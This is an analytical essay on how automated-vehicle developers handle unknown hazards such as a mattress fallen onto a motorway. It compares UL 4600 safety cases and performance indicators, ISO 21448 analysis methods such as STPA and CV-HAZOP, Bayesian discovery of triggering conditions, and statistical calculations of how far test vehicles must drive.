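
The numbering seems to follow the strength of each entry. In these references, a 2 in the fourth position marks a requirement, a 3 marks a high recommendation, and a 6 marks an explanatory note.

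Clause 5.4.3 applies well to the mattress example. A team can put a mattress on a test track, but it cannot reproduce the full variety of objects that fall off vans. For this part of the evidence, the standard requires measurements from the vehicle's actual use.

### What it takes to set a prompt aside

Developers "only have to do the stuff that matters," Koopman told Mobility Engineering, although the length of the lists has led some people to think that they must respond to every line. Developers still have to justify their selection. The scope text of the third edition (UL, 2023) requires them to consider all the prompt elements and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. They may exclude a troublesome condition from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk.

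UL gives the example of a developer who excludes snow from the ODD. The safety case still covers snow because it may fall without warning during a trip. The developer argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. The developer must also provide evidence that snow is rare enough in the area to make the added risk from occasional in-lane stops acceptable. In another of UL's examples, a developer uses maps and geofencing to exclude unpaved roads without lane markings. The argument must then also cover paved roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing.

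If a developer tried to exclude mattresses in the same way, the argument about frequency might work, since records of lost cargo could show that mattresses are rare on the roads in question. But the argument about the vehicle's response would fail, because the vehicle cannot stop for a mattress it has not detected.

UL 4600 does not assume a structured environment, so a safety case that depends on one must expressly rule out unstructured environments. The scope text gives the example of a vehicle directed into a farm field for overflow parking, with cows and hay bales scattered about. Another example is a street with falling pieces of burning debris and fire hoses across it. The developer must account for the risk in both cases, but the vehicle does not have to provide full service there.

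Koopman and Widen still see a weakness in UL 4600's definition of a safety case, shared with a British military standard, which limits the case to "a given application in a given environment". In older systems a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather, kept the machine within that environment. A driverless vehicle has to do so itself, and must also respond safely when an unforeseen event forces it out of its ODD. Koopman and Widen would therefore delete the reference to the environment. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) also asks who or what handles the departure. UL 4600's rule on exclusions already requires developers to answer that question for conditions they have named, such as snow, but it gives no comparable starting point for an object nobody has named.

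### Hazards, sensing and perception

A developer would first enter debris in the hazard log. UL 4600 requires this log and also helps developers find hazards by supplying candidates, which Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, call "seeded hazard lists". UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* lists hazard logs among the requirements that changed in 2022. The first edition's wording on freedom of method is therefore not confirmed for 2023, although the later scope text still allows different kinds of argument.

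Hoss and colleagues examined sections 8.3 to 8.5, which cover sensing, perception and machine learning, in the December 2019 voting version. According to the description accompanying UL (2019), the vast majority of that version is identical to the first edition. However, UL revised the sensor and object-tracking requirements in section 8 for the second edition, so the clause numbers and wording that Hoss and colleagues report may differ from those in the 2023 edition.

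The 2023 scope of UL 4600 expressly includes operation with sensor data that may be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Lidar points that make a mattress look like part of the road are misleading in this sense, even though the lidar measures each distance correctly. A developer therefore has to show more than that the lidar meets its data sheet.

Clause 8.4.1 of the voting version contains the claim that perception provides acceptable functional performance. According to Hoss and colleagues, developers must support this claim with at least the false negative rate and the false positive rate. A false positive is an object that perception reports but that does not exist. Developers may add "other relevant metrics". As elsewhere in the standard, they choose how to test and what rates to accept.

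An overall false negative rate is a poor measure of how well a network detects rare objects. Suppose annotators have marked a million objects in recorded drives and the network misses 500 of them, a rate of 0.05 percent. The recordings also contain three mattresses, and the network misses all three. The rate stays at 0.05 percent if the annotators had no label for mattresses and left them unmarked, and it still rounds to 0.05 percent (503 in 1,000,003) if they marked them. The developer could report a correct figure in the safety case even though the vehicle fails to detect every mattress. A separate rate for objects outside the label set would show the problem, but in the voting version that rate would be optional.

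The developer also has to defend the label set over time. The 2023 scope requires a safety case to address changes in object types during a vehicle's life. A label set chosen before electric scooters became common would have needed review, even if it had been complete at the start.

The same scope text covers training data, since it includes the effects of "inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or biased data". For example, Koopman and Widen write that if the training data show too few people in yellow clothing, a network may fail to recognize a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It may also treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as harmless plastic. They consider it a fundamental difficulty of machine learning that networks have trouble recognizing safety-relevant features that their training did not capture. For the mattress, the developer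 knows or can find out that no recording shows one, so the safety case needs a reason why the vehicle will respond acceptably anyway, perhaps that a separate detector registers any solid obstacle, whatever its class.

### How the standard defines a safety performance indicator

A developer may argue all these points well and still be wrong about what happens on the road. Clause 16.1.1 of UL 4600 therefore requires the safety case to include safety performance indicators (SPIs). The 2023 edition, as quoted by Ratiu and colleagues, defines an SPI as "a metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim".

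Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, had proposed this wording because the first edition's definition was too broad. Note 16.1.1.6.1 described SPIs as performance metrics specifically related to safety, and people had begun to apply the term to measurements such as how smoothly a vehicle takes corners. Under the narrower definition, a measurement is an SPI only if it has a threshold and belongs to a claim in the safety case. For example, a camera that misses one percent of objects may or may not be good enough, depending on what the other sensors detect. Its miss rate becomes an SPI once the developer has worked out a limit for that camera in that vehicle and named the claim that depends on it.

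When the measurement crosses the threshold, the SPI is "false" and the claim has failed. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its SPI remains true, because an indicator detects only some of the ways a claim can fail.

Lagging SPIs count losses that have already happened, such as collisions, while leading SPIs count events that tend to come before losses, such as pedestrians missed by one sensor but detected by another. Note 16.2.2.6.2 of the 2023 edition rules out relying on lagging SPIs alone. Koopman also lists the rate at which several sensors fail together as a possible SPI. This would be useful in the mattress example because camera, lidar and radar may all have difficulty detecting it.

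### An indicator for the mattress

An SPI for the mattress could test this claim: "On motorways, perception detects solid objects in the vehicle's lane at least 90 meters ahead, with no more than two exceptions per million kilometers." The metric is the number of solid objects per million kilometers that first enter the object list at less than 90 meters, although the vehicle had a clear view of them, and the threshold is two.

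The developer needs to derive the threshold. For example, suppose the developer accepts one collision with debris per 10 million kilometers, and tests indicate that one late detection in 20 ends in a collision. In the other 19, the vehicle steers around the object or the object lies at the edge of the lane. The threshold is then 20 late detections per 10 million kilometers, or two per million. The mattress that perception detects at 60 meters counts as a late detection whether or not the vehicle hits it.

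If the fleet drives 5 million kilometers in a month and records 14 late detections, the rate is 2.8 per million and the SPI is false. The team should expect some of these alarms to occur by chance. If the detections are independent, a fleet with a true rate of two per million would record 14 or more in about one month in seven. Koopman and Kane discuss the same difficulty with a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometers. A single incident does not show that the vehicle has exceeded the budget, so the developer has to look at the whole fleet's history. It would be sensible to set the measuring period and the permitted excess before the data arrive.

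A worse gap is that the indicator logs nothing when perception never detects the mattress, so a vehicle that overlooks every mattress gets a perfect score. The team could add a lagging indicator that counts impacts registered by the accelerometer when the object list showed an empty lane, with a threshold of one per 10 million kilometers, but it would reveal a missed mattress only after the vehicle had hit it. The team could also have staff or a slower, more accurate program review a random sample of recordings for objects that the vehicle overlooked. This would give a leading measurement of some undetected objects, if the reviewers can recognize a mattress that the vehicle could not.

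### From field data back to the safety case

UL 4600 requires developers to act on what they measure. In the 2023 edition, clause 16.3.1 covers collecting metric data and SPI violations, and clause 16.3.2 covers using SPI data to improve the vehicle. Clause 16.3.3 covers using data outside the SPIs to validate the indicators and improve their predictive power. Fratrik and Nneji describe the purpose as finding and fixing the root cause, which may be in the testing, operation, procedures or training data. Developers should use what they learn to improve the vehicle, the safety case and the evaluation of risk.

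Suppose a vehicle in the fleet hits a mattress and the team finds that a filter had discarded it as cardboard. The event is a surprise because the safety case did not anticipate it, and it would have been one even if the mattress had slid aside harmlessly. Besides correcting the filter, the team has to amend the claim that the filter discards only harmless objects, add the mattress to the hazard log and ask what else the filter discards. Recordings in which the car ahead swerved for no visible reason would be useful data outside the SPIs.

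Note 9.1.4.6.3 requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration for which they collected it, so a million uneventful kilometers with the old filter do not automatically count for the corrected software. Prompt 14.6.2.2 then applies to the SPIs themselves.

The feedback requirement obliges developers to respond to unknowns after release, but they must also have an acceptable safety case at release. An SPI with no field data cannot provide that case. There is a separate dispute about how much a safety argument can rely on later monitoring.

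### The burden of proof compared with ISO 21448

Koopman and Widen argue that ISO 21448 presumes developers can find and mitigate enough scenarios, objects and events before deployment. That may be impossible if hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that many kinds of event are each very rare but together account for much of the risk. They consider UL 4600 more realistic because it lets a developer expect the risk to be acceptable at release while conceding that this expectation is substantially uncertain.

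Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, draws the contrast a little too sharply. ISO 21448 also allows for uncertainty, since it requires "sufficient confidence" about unknown scenarios, and it has its own clause on field monitoring. The standards differ more in how they organize the evidence. In ISO 21448, the central evidence about unknowns is the result of the developer's own validation strategy. UL 4600 requires the developer to address a long list of specific matters and attach measurable thresholds to claims. If a vehicle then fails to detect a mattress, the failure counts against an identifiable claim in the safety case and is harder to dismiss as bad luck.

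Neither standard specifies how much proof is required. UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case", which leaves the developer to propose the limit. ISO defines harm as injury to people, but a loss in UL 4600 can also be injury to an animal or damage to property or the environment. A collision with the mattress that only ruins the vehicle's bumper therefore still belongs in the risk calculation under UL 4600.

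The 2023 scope of UL 4600 names ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as standards that developers can meet to help support the safety case, though UL does not require this. Koopman calls UL 4600 an umbrella over the other standards. A team that has followed ISO 21448 could therefore use its validation results for unknown scenarios as evidence for the claim about solid objects in the lane. It would still have to explain why the results support that claim and supply the SPI.

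### Whether the lists can keep up

A fair criticism of lists of prompts is that they can include only objects that someone has already thought of or encountered. In 2021 Koopman expected updates to the standard every year or two, but the 2023 edition was still the latest in mid-2026. Its prompts therefore contain nothing that developers learned in the three years after it appeared.

In clause 1.6 of the 2023 edition of UL 4600, UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete safety case. It also says the prompt lists are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever is relevant to their vehicle and its ODD. The Robot Report quotes UL as describing the safety case itself as "just one of many important parts" of safety assurance.

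This answer is honest, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to the developer. One team may read about black tire treads on black asphalt, test with a tire tread and move on. Another may treat the tread as one example of a broader category and also test with gray foam and roofing felt. Both can present an argument and a test result for the same prompt, and clause 1.6 gives the assessor no rule for deciding when a team has added enough.

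## The view that analysis before release can find most triggering conditions

Many safety engineers would argue that a systematic search can find most triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into hazardous behavior, while the vehicle is still in development and cannot hurt the public. They would list the ways a sensor can fail instead of the objects it might miss. A team that tests with a tire tread, then gray foam, then roofing felt could keep adding objects forever, but a lidar can fail to register an object in only so many ways, and engineers can work these out from how a lidar works. The same is true of radar, cameras and, with more difficulty, the software that interprets their data.

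The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) makes this argument in full. The association objects that long test drives cannot guarantee that the vehicle has met every relevant factor. Databases of recorded traffic have the same gap, and they consist mostly of images and trajectories, which often don't show why perception failed. Analysis starts from the causes instead, and it can begin before a prototype exists, when adding another type of sensor is still fairly cheap.

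### Listing the ways a sensor can fail

The association concedes that natural phenomena and traffic combine in effectively infinite ways. It therefore divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and asks what can disturb each. A radar disturbance must alter the frequency, phase or strength of the wave returning from an object, or mask the wave with noise and unwanted echoes. For lidar, the association lists disturbances to scan timing and to the strength and direction of the returning pulse, as well as stray signals. For cameras, it lists disturbances in the optics, the image sensor and the image processing, and then in the software that extracts features, classifies objects, estimates their position and tracks them.

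Engineers then draw up a table for each sensor, with causes in the rows and physical mechanisms in the columns. The radar table's many rows include mud on the sensor cover, swarming insects, metal joints in the road and noise barriers, and its entries give the impact as small, medium or great. Causes in the same column count as interchangeable. For example, an even film of water and an even layer of mud both weaken the radar signal, so a tester can use either, provided the test is at least as severe as anything in the ODD. This makes the search finite, because testers can run a few tests per mechanism instead of one for every substance that could stick to a car.

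ISO 34502, published in November 2022 for automated driving on limited-access highways, has annexes on a "physics principles scenario-based approach" and on perception-related critical scenarios. The Japanese framework also covers ordinary roads. Its categories include animals, fixed installations and fallen objects, the last of which would cover a mattress in the lane.

### Working backward from a hazard

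A table of sensor disturbances does not show which of them would make a vehicle behave dangerously. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), one of the methods ISO 21448 suggests for finding triggering conditions, starts from possible accidents. Analysts treat each accident as the result of a wrong or missing command and ask what could make the command wrong or missing.

In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a Level 4 vehicle and recorded what each step produced. They first wrote down a hazard, that the vehicle comes too close to a pedestrian, and two behaviors that could cause it: failing to brake to a stop and leaving the lane. Next they drew the control structure, a diagram of the commands and measurements that components send each other. They then used a set of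 guide words to ask what would happen if each command were missing, wrong, too early or late, or too long or short.

This gave 14 unsafe control actions. In one, the motion controller sends no brake command although a pedestrian is in the lane. The team set aside two that involved mistakes by a remote human operator and wrote 103 "loss scenarios" describing possible causes of the other 12. Only 55 of these scenarios could have a triggering condition in the sense of ISO 21448, since the rest mainly involved faults in control units or communication networks. The team then identified 18 circumstances around the vehicle that could explain the 55 scenarios, such as low sun that blinds the sensors.

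Some of the 18 conditions could each explain more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions. A developer who learns that low sun is more common than expected can use these links to find which components and behaviors it affects. Graubohm and colleagues consider this method more directed than brainstorming and less dependent on individual experience.

They also stress that STPA does not identify the hazards it starts from. An analysis that omits a hazardous behavior also omits every command and scenario that could lead to it. They consider it an open question whether anyone can adequately check how thorough such an analysis is. They deliberately kept their own 18 conditions coarse, with only four entries for rain and dirt, while ISO 21448 also distinguishes sleet, hail, fog and different forms of snow.

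### Guide words for computer vision

The last step of STPA, from "perception delivers wrong information" to "low sun", still depends on somebody thinking of low sun. Guide words can help with this step too. In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which chemical engineers use for industrial plants, a group combines each parameter of a system with words such as "no", "more" and "other than", and asks what each combination could mean.

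*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision. It modeled vision as a flow of information from light sources, through a medium such as air, to objects, the camera and finally the algorithm. Information can be lost at every stage. The team combined the stages' 52 parameters with 17 guide words to get 884 combinations. Some combinations had several meanings and others none, and the final list had 947 entries. The work took nine experts one year, according to a project summary by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

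Combining an object's texture with "no", for example, gives an object with a uniform surface. A stereo camera measures distance by matching points between its left and right images, and it finds no reliable matches on a uniform surface. Combining reflectance with "close" gives a reflective object so near that the algorithm mistakes the reflected scene for a real one.

The team then checked whether such entries predict errors. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 relevant to stereo vision and marked where these entries occur in three public test datasets. The team ran six stereo algorithms on the images. The share of wrong pixels in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the share in the whole image, depending on the algorithm and dataset. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the marked areas does not explain the difference.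 *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) later confirmed, using nine algorithms and five datasets, the link between marked hazards and difficult images.

KITTI, the dataset of road scenes, gave the most erratic results in the first study. Its reference distances come from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb the scanner too. The reference data covered 46 percent of the pixels overall but only 37 percent in the marked areas. Testers who use such data therefore have fewer reference distances to check against in the areas that are hardest for perception.

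### Letting the errors point to a missing condition

STPA and HAZOP require people to think of a condition before they look for its effects. A team from Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern started instead with errors that the known conditions don't explain.

In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021) first modeled the known conditions as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table giving the probabilities of each effect for every combination of its causes. Two lidar experts drew the arrows. In their diagram, weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections. Reflections, together with how much of an object is hidden or cut off from view, affect whether the lidar system misses it. The team filled in the tables by counting cases in about 20,000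 labeled instances, mostly from highways near Stuttgart. For example, if the system missed 60 of 200 partly hidden vehicles, the table entry would be 30 percent.

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) then used the network to find conditions missing from it. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the network includes only one cause, whether another object partly hides the vehicle, and the training data contain 999 vehicles.

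| View of the vehicle | Result | Number | Probability, given the view | p-value range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Missed | 8 | 1% | 0 to 0.9% | 1 |
| Partly hidden | Missed | 60 | 30% | 0.8 to 6.9% | 0.69 |
| Partly hidden | Detected | 140 | 70% | 6.8 to 20.9% | 0 |
| Clear | Detected | 791 | 99% | 20.8 to 100% | 0 |

The p-value measures how unusual a result is compared with the training data. It is a range because many vehicles share the same probability. If *N* is the number of training vehicles, *L* the number with a less probable result and *E* the number with an equally probable one, the range runs from *L*/(*N* + 1) to (*L* + *E* + 1)/(*N* + 1). For a missed vehicle that is partly hidden, this gives 8/1000 to 69/1000.

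Adee and colleagues chose a significance level of 5 percent. A result scores 1 if its whole range lies below 5 percent and 0 if its whole range lies above. Otherwise the score is the fraction of the range below 5 percent, so a range of 0.8 to 6.9 percent scores (5 − 0.8)/(6.9 − 0.8) = 0.69. The analyst adds the scores of all vehicles in a new scene and flags the scene if the sum exceeds 5 percent of the number of vehicles.

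In a scene with 30 vehicles, the limit is 1.5. Each miss in clear view adds 1 to the score, so the scene passes if there is one such miss, but the analyst flags it if there are three. With a miss rate of 1 percent, chance alone would produce three or more such misses in only about one scene in 300, so the misses probably result from something the network lacks. An expert looks at the recording and sees that all three vehicles were standing on a car transporter.

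The expert adds "on a trailer" to the network as a possible cause and counts again. Suppose the training data include ten vehicles on trailers, all in clear view, and the lidar system missed six of them. A vehicle on a trailer now has a 60 percent probability of being missed. Sixty-six training vehicles have less probable results, so the p-value range starts at 6.6 percent, and each of the three misses scores 0. The scene is no longer unusual, which supports the expert's guess.

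On real data, the procedure flagged 3.7 percent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. In the run that flagged the most scenes for missed objects, experts saw a possible new condition in 33 of 62 scenes and could not explain the other 29. Their findings included cars on a trailer, dense traffic, the dimensions of vehicles and construction sites. They also found a mistake in the reference labels eight times.

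Adding traffic density to the network cut the number of flagged scenes by about a quarter, and the experts accepted it as a condition. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving increased the number by 29 percent, so they rejected it. Adding whether the driving was in a city or on a highway made little difference, but city streets made up less than half a percent of the data. The team could not test its guess about cars on trailers because the dataset had no label for them. The statistics can show that a condition is probably missing, but people still have to recognize the condition and label it.

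### Generating scenarios by computer

Once a team has a list of conditions, software can combine them into far more scenarios than people could write. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 articles about programs and methods that do this. They derived two requirements from ISO 21448: the scenarios must model the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse, and they must help reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. They concluded that scenarios from existing techniques do not meet these requirements.

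The reviewers tested the first requirement by looking for gaps in the approaches that addressed everything from road layout to weather. Every automated approach lacked something that a real ODD would probably contain, such as gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings or a traffic light with a defective bulb. However, the reviewers thought these techniques could cover a narrowly limited ODD.

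The second requirement is difficult because the techniques have different strengths. Optimization programs search for the situation in which a particular vehicle performs worst. They find hazardous scenarios but may converge on one bad case and leave other possibilities unexplored. Programs that combine elements systematically explore more widely but do not target hazards. Recorded traffic yields realistic scenarios but is limited by what was recorded. Birkemeyer and colleagues recommend combining the techniques. Patel and colleagues describe one such attempt and note that it still depends on expert knowledge.

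A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as unknown. Birkemeyer and colleagues treat a scenario as unknown unless it comes from observation, an existing database or an expert, so a new combination of familiar elements counts as unknown. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses the word in much the same way. The framework turns conditions such as occlusion, clutter or a narrow passage into layouts on a symbolic grid and runs them in a simulator. If the navigation software violates a safety boundary, it flags the layout as an area 3 (unknown and hazardous) scenario. This can uncover a dangerous arrangement that no engineer had considered, but the format already included all of its parts.

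### Which method could have produced the mattress

A search for triggering conditions can only combine the conditions it starts with. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2022) compiled a database of conditions from Annex C of ISO 21448 and a British taxonomy, and applied it to the emergency brake of a robot vehicle with four lidars. Their published examples are heavy snow, fog and rain, and they describe the obstacle only as "a static object". Their software removes the ground from the lidar data before it maps obstacles. That step could also remove a flat mattress, but varying the weather around a generic obstacle is unlikely to reveal this.

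STPA would do better if the analysts began with the hazard of hitting any solid object. They would soon reach the scenario in which the planner sends no brake command because the object list shows an empty lane, even if nobody had thought of a mattress. If they had considered only pedestrians, as in the published example, they would not have reached it. Finding this scenario is valuable, but it does not tell the team which objects would be missing from the list.

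The HAZOP checklist comes closer. Its entry for objects without texture fits a plain gray mattress viewed by a stereo camera, although the experts were thinking about surfaces rather than lost cargo.

The statistical test of Adee and colleagues could point to the mattress if someone had recorded one and an annotator had labeled it. With the 5 percent limit in the worked example, one missed object in clear view is enough to flag any scene with fewer than 20 objects. But the test counts misses against the annotators' labels, so it would not count an unlabeled mattress as a miss.

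Language models cover many more objects than any of these lists. A current model will readily list mattresses when asked what falls off vans, and probably paddling pools with a little more prompting, so the team no longer depends on its own imagination for the names of objects. Someone must still give the simulated mattress realistic lidar returns or put a real one on a test track. A framework that describes scenes as positions on a grid also has no obvious place for the low contrast between gray foam and gray asphalt.

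### Coverage of a list and coverage of the world

Developers often report the results of such searches as coverage, the share of listed items that their tests include. Zendel and colleagues propose coverage as a measure of a dataset's completeness. They counted 76 of the 289 hazards relevant to stereo vision in KITTI, or 26 percent. The figure is useful for comparing datasets, and each missing entry describes a test that someone could add. But the 289 hazards come from the experts' list, which the team did not regard as final. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, a later work on the same checklist, reports over 1,000 entries. When a relevant hazard that KITTI lacks is added to the list, KITTI's coverage falls even though its images have not changed.

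*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a coverage score based on 21 driving behaviors. A developer would label each segment of a fleet's recordings with the behavior it exercises and the conditions, then compute which behaviors the fleet has covered. A fleet could cover all 21 behaviors without encountering an unusual object such as a mattress on the road.

No one can calculate the corresponding figure for the world. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, argue that an ODD can only be a coarse description, because it is practically impossible to determine all the properties of the world that matter to a network. Their example is electric scooters, which developers had not foreseen and many datasets do not contain. A network would generally classify the riders as pedestrians. A test suite that fully covered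 a list of conditions written before scooters appeared would still have had full coverage of that list afterward. Abrecht and colleagues suggest collecting data under varied conditions on real roads, partly because the recordings contain details that nobody specified.

The Japanese framework avoids the problem by evaluating only events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Developers should collect unforeseeable events and use them to improve the system, but the evaluation excludes them. The association also excludes cargo that looks likely to fall from a vehicle ahead, because it considers anticipating this a matter for competition between manufacturers. The evaluation therefore covers a loose mattress on a van only after it falls off. These limits are defensible for a common test program, but they would not satisfy ISO 21448, which also requires developers to argue that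 the risk from scenarios they have not identified is acceptable.

### Conditions defined by physical effect

Defenders of analysis can reply that a good list describes effects, such as "low, solid and the color of the road", rather than objects. Electric scooters would be new to a list of vehicle types, but a list of effects would already include thin metal tubes that return few lidar points. Error rates were higher in Zendel's marked areas, which is evidence that conditions described this way predict errors.

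The interchangeability rule makes the reply practical because one test can cover a range of objects. A team could build a foam slab with the lowest height and reflectivity it expects in the ODD and measure how far away the vehicle detects it. If the lidar detects a slab at 90 meters that reflects 5 percent of the laser light, it should also detect one of the same size and shape that reflects 10 percent, since more light comes back. The team still has to decide where the range ends. For weather, the Japanese framework uses legal limits, such as closing a road when visibility drops below 50 meters, and statistics on rain and brightness. Lost cargo has no legal minimum height, and statistics on its reflectivity would be hard to find.

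This reasoning works best when perception misses the mattress because too little signal comes back, and is weaker when a neural network assigns the wrong class. A network may recognize the duller slab and misclassify the brighter one because the duller one resembles something in its training data. The Japanese catalogue lists classification among the places where camera perception can go wrong, but engineers cannot rank objects by how hard they are to classify as they can by reflected light. Testing the whole vehicle helps somewhat, because the association requires the vehicle to avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, even while something disturbs its perception. A vehicle that brakes for the slab therefore passes whatever label it gives the slab.

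This approach is hardest to apply to the filters that discard harmless objects. The vehicle might detect the mattress at 120 meters, measure it correctly and still dismiss it as cardboard, because a flattened cardboard box can match a thin mattress in height, color and reflectivity. Weight is the difference that matters in a collision, and cameras, lidar and radar cannot measure it.

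## The view that testing can put a statistical limit on unknown risk

An engineer who cannot predict whether a perception system will mistake a mattress for cardboard can still measure how often such mistakes happen. If a test vehicle drives far enough on the roads where customers will use it, it will encounter mattresses, cardboard boxes and unforeseen objects or events about as often as it will after release. Testers can count how often the vehicle behaves hazardously without first listing the hazards, and the count includes failures that no one predicted and no one can explain.

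*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) treats test driving as random sampling from the "operational profile", the distribution of situations in real use. Random sampling tends to find the weaknesses that cause the most failures first. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing dozens of those faults could leave the risk almost unchanged. A search for scenarios has no natural stopping point, because a team that has covered its whole list still has no estimate of how often the vehicle will crash.

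### How far the vehicle would have to drive

Annex C of ISO 21448 calculates a test distance for an emergency braking system, using the example of hard braking for no reason as the hazardous behavior. The calculation first requires an acceptable rate of hazardous events, *A*. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the annex derives *A* from the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, though other benchmarks are possible. The calculation then assumes that hazardous events occur independently and at a constant average rate, so the number of events follows a Poisson distribution.

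If a vehicle's true rate is *R*, it has *R* × τ events on average over a distance τ, and the probability of no event at all is e^(−*R*τ). A vehicle exactly at the limit therefore passes an event-free test with probability e^(−*A*τ), and a worse vehicle passes less often. The testers decide what chance α they will tolerate of passing a vehicle that is too dangerous. Setting e^(−*A*τ) equal to α gives the distance:

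τ = −ln(α) / *A*

The confidence level is 1 − α. For illustration, let *A* be one event per 100 million kilometers.

| Confidence | α | −ln(α) | Event-free distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.33 | 1.11 | 111 million km |
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 300 million km |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 461 million km |

Betschinske and colleagues write that raising the confidence level from the annex's 67 percent to 99 percent multiplies the test distance by 4.6. The formula gives 461 million kilometers divided by 111 million, or about 4.15. Their 4.6 is the ratio to a test of length 1/*A*, here 100 million kilometers, which corresponds to 63 percent confidence. The error doesn't affect their point that high confidence requires very long tests. A hundred test vehicles driving day and night at an average of 80 km/h cover 70 million kilometers a year, so they would need more than four years for the 95 percent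 test.

Passing at 95 percent confidence means that a vehicle whose true event rate equals the limit would have had only a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean that the vehicle has a 95 percent probability of being safe. Vehicles with a true rate below the limit can also fail. A vehicle at half the limit has a 22 percent chance of driving 300 million kilometers without an event, and one at a tenth of the limit still fails about a quarter of the time.

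After an event, the testers can't just extend the test, because each extension gives a bad vehicle another chance to pass by luck. They could plan from the start to tolerate one event, but the 95 percent test then grows to 474 million kilometers. Without such a plan, they must start again from zero. If a vehicle hits a mattress after 290 million kilometers, for example, the team learns something valuable about that hazard but can't count those kilometers toward its statistical argument.

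### Splitting the rate into parts

Few developers can drive such distances, so Annex C also offers ways to shorten them. One relies on hazardous behavior usually causing no harm. It divides the acceptable rate of harm by the product of the probabilities that the circumstances allow harm, that nobody regains control, and that the outcome is severe enough to count. This gives a higher acceptable rate for the behavior itself.

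Suppose the hazardous behavior is that the vehicle keeps its speed toward a solid object in its lane, and the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.04. One harmful event per 100 million kilometers then corresponds to one hazardous behavior per 4 million kilometers, and the event-free test distance needed for 95 percent confidence falls from 300 million kilometers to 12 million.

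Betschinske and colleagues rate this method highly but relay some warnings. Several hazardous behaviors may lead to the same harm, and the developer then has to add up their contributions. The probabilities may also depend on the vehicle, since an automated vehicle influences which situations it gets into. Unknown objects add another difficulty, because the severity value of 0.1 can only come from objects people have already hit. That value would be far too low if unknown objects are more like concrete blocks than mattresses.

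Annex C can also split the hazardous behavior itself into the rate at which a trigger occurs and the probability that the vehicle fails when it does:

rate of hazardous behavior = rate of trigger × probability of failure given the trigger

Testing for a named trigger can require far less driving. Suppose traffic records establish, with 97.5 percent confidence, that a vehicle meets at most one mattress per 10 million kilometers. If *A* is one collision per 100 million kilometers, the vehicle may fail in at most one encounter out of ten. Thirty-six successful stops on a test track establish that with 97.5 percent confidence, because a vehicle that failed one time in ten would stop successfully all 36 times with a probability of only 0.9³⁶, or about 2.3 percent. The two chances of error add up to at most 5 percent, so the traffic records and 36 track tests can replace 300 million kilometers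 of driving, provided the mattresses and the light on the track resemble those on the road.

The result covers only mattresses, however, and it uses up the whole allowance of one collision per 100 million kilometers. Every other object adds its own risk, equal to its rate of occurrence multiplied by its failure probability. The team can't estimate either factor for an object that nobody has named, because it can't look up how often the object occurs or test it on the track.

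### What changes if the trigger is any object

In the annex's example, the hazardous behavior is detecting an object too late or not at all, and the trigger is the presence of an object. This wording covers the paddling pool and everything else nobody has listed, but it also removes most of the reduction in required testing.

Suppose a vehicle meets a solid, stationary object other than another vehicle in its path at most once per 100,000 kilometers. To stay below one collision per 100 million kilometers, it must fail in fewer than one of every 1,000 encounters. Showing this with 97.5 percent confidence takes about 3,700 encounters without a failure. A vehicle would have to drive about 370 million kilometers on the road to meet that many objects, compared with 300 million for the undivided test, because the permitted error is divided between two estimates.

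The split therefore saves effort only if the encounters come from somewhere other than the test drives, and then their mix has to match the mix on the road. Suppose the team chooses 3,700 tires, pallets and mattresses, and the vehicle stops for all of them. If other kinds of objects make up one percent of real encounters and the vehicle hits a fifth of those, it fails in one encounter out of 500, twice the permitted rate. The team could not detect this from the track results. A random sample of the debris that road crews remove from motorways would be better, though it would miss objects that blew away before the crews arrived.

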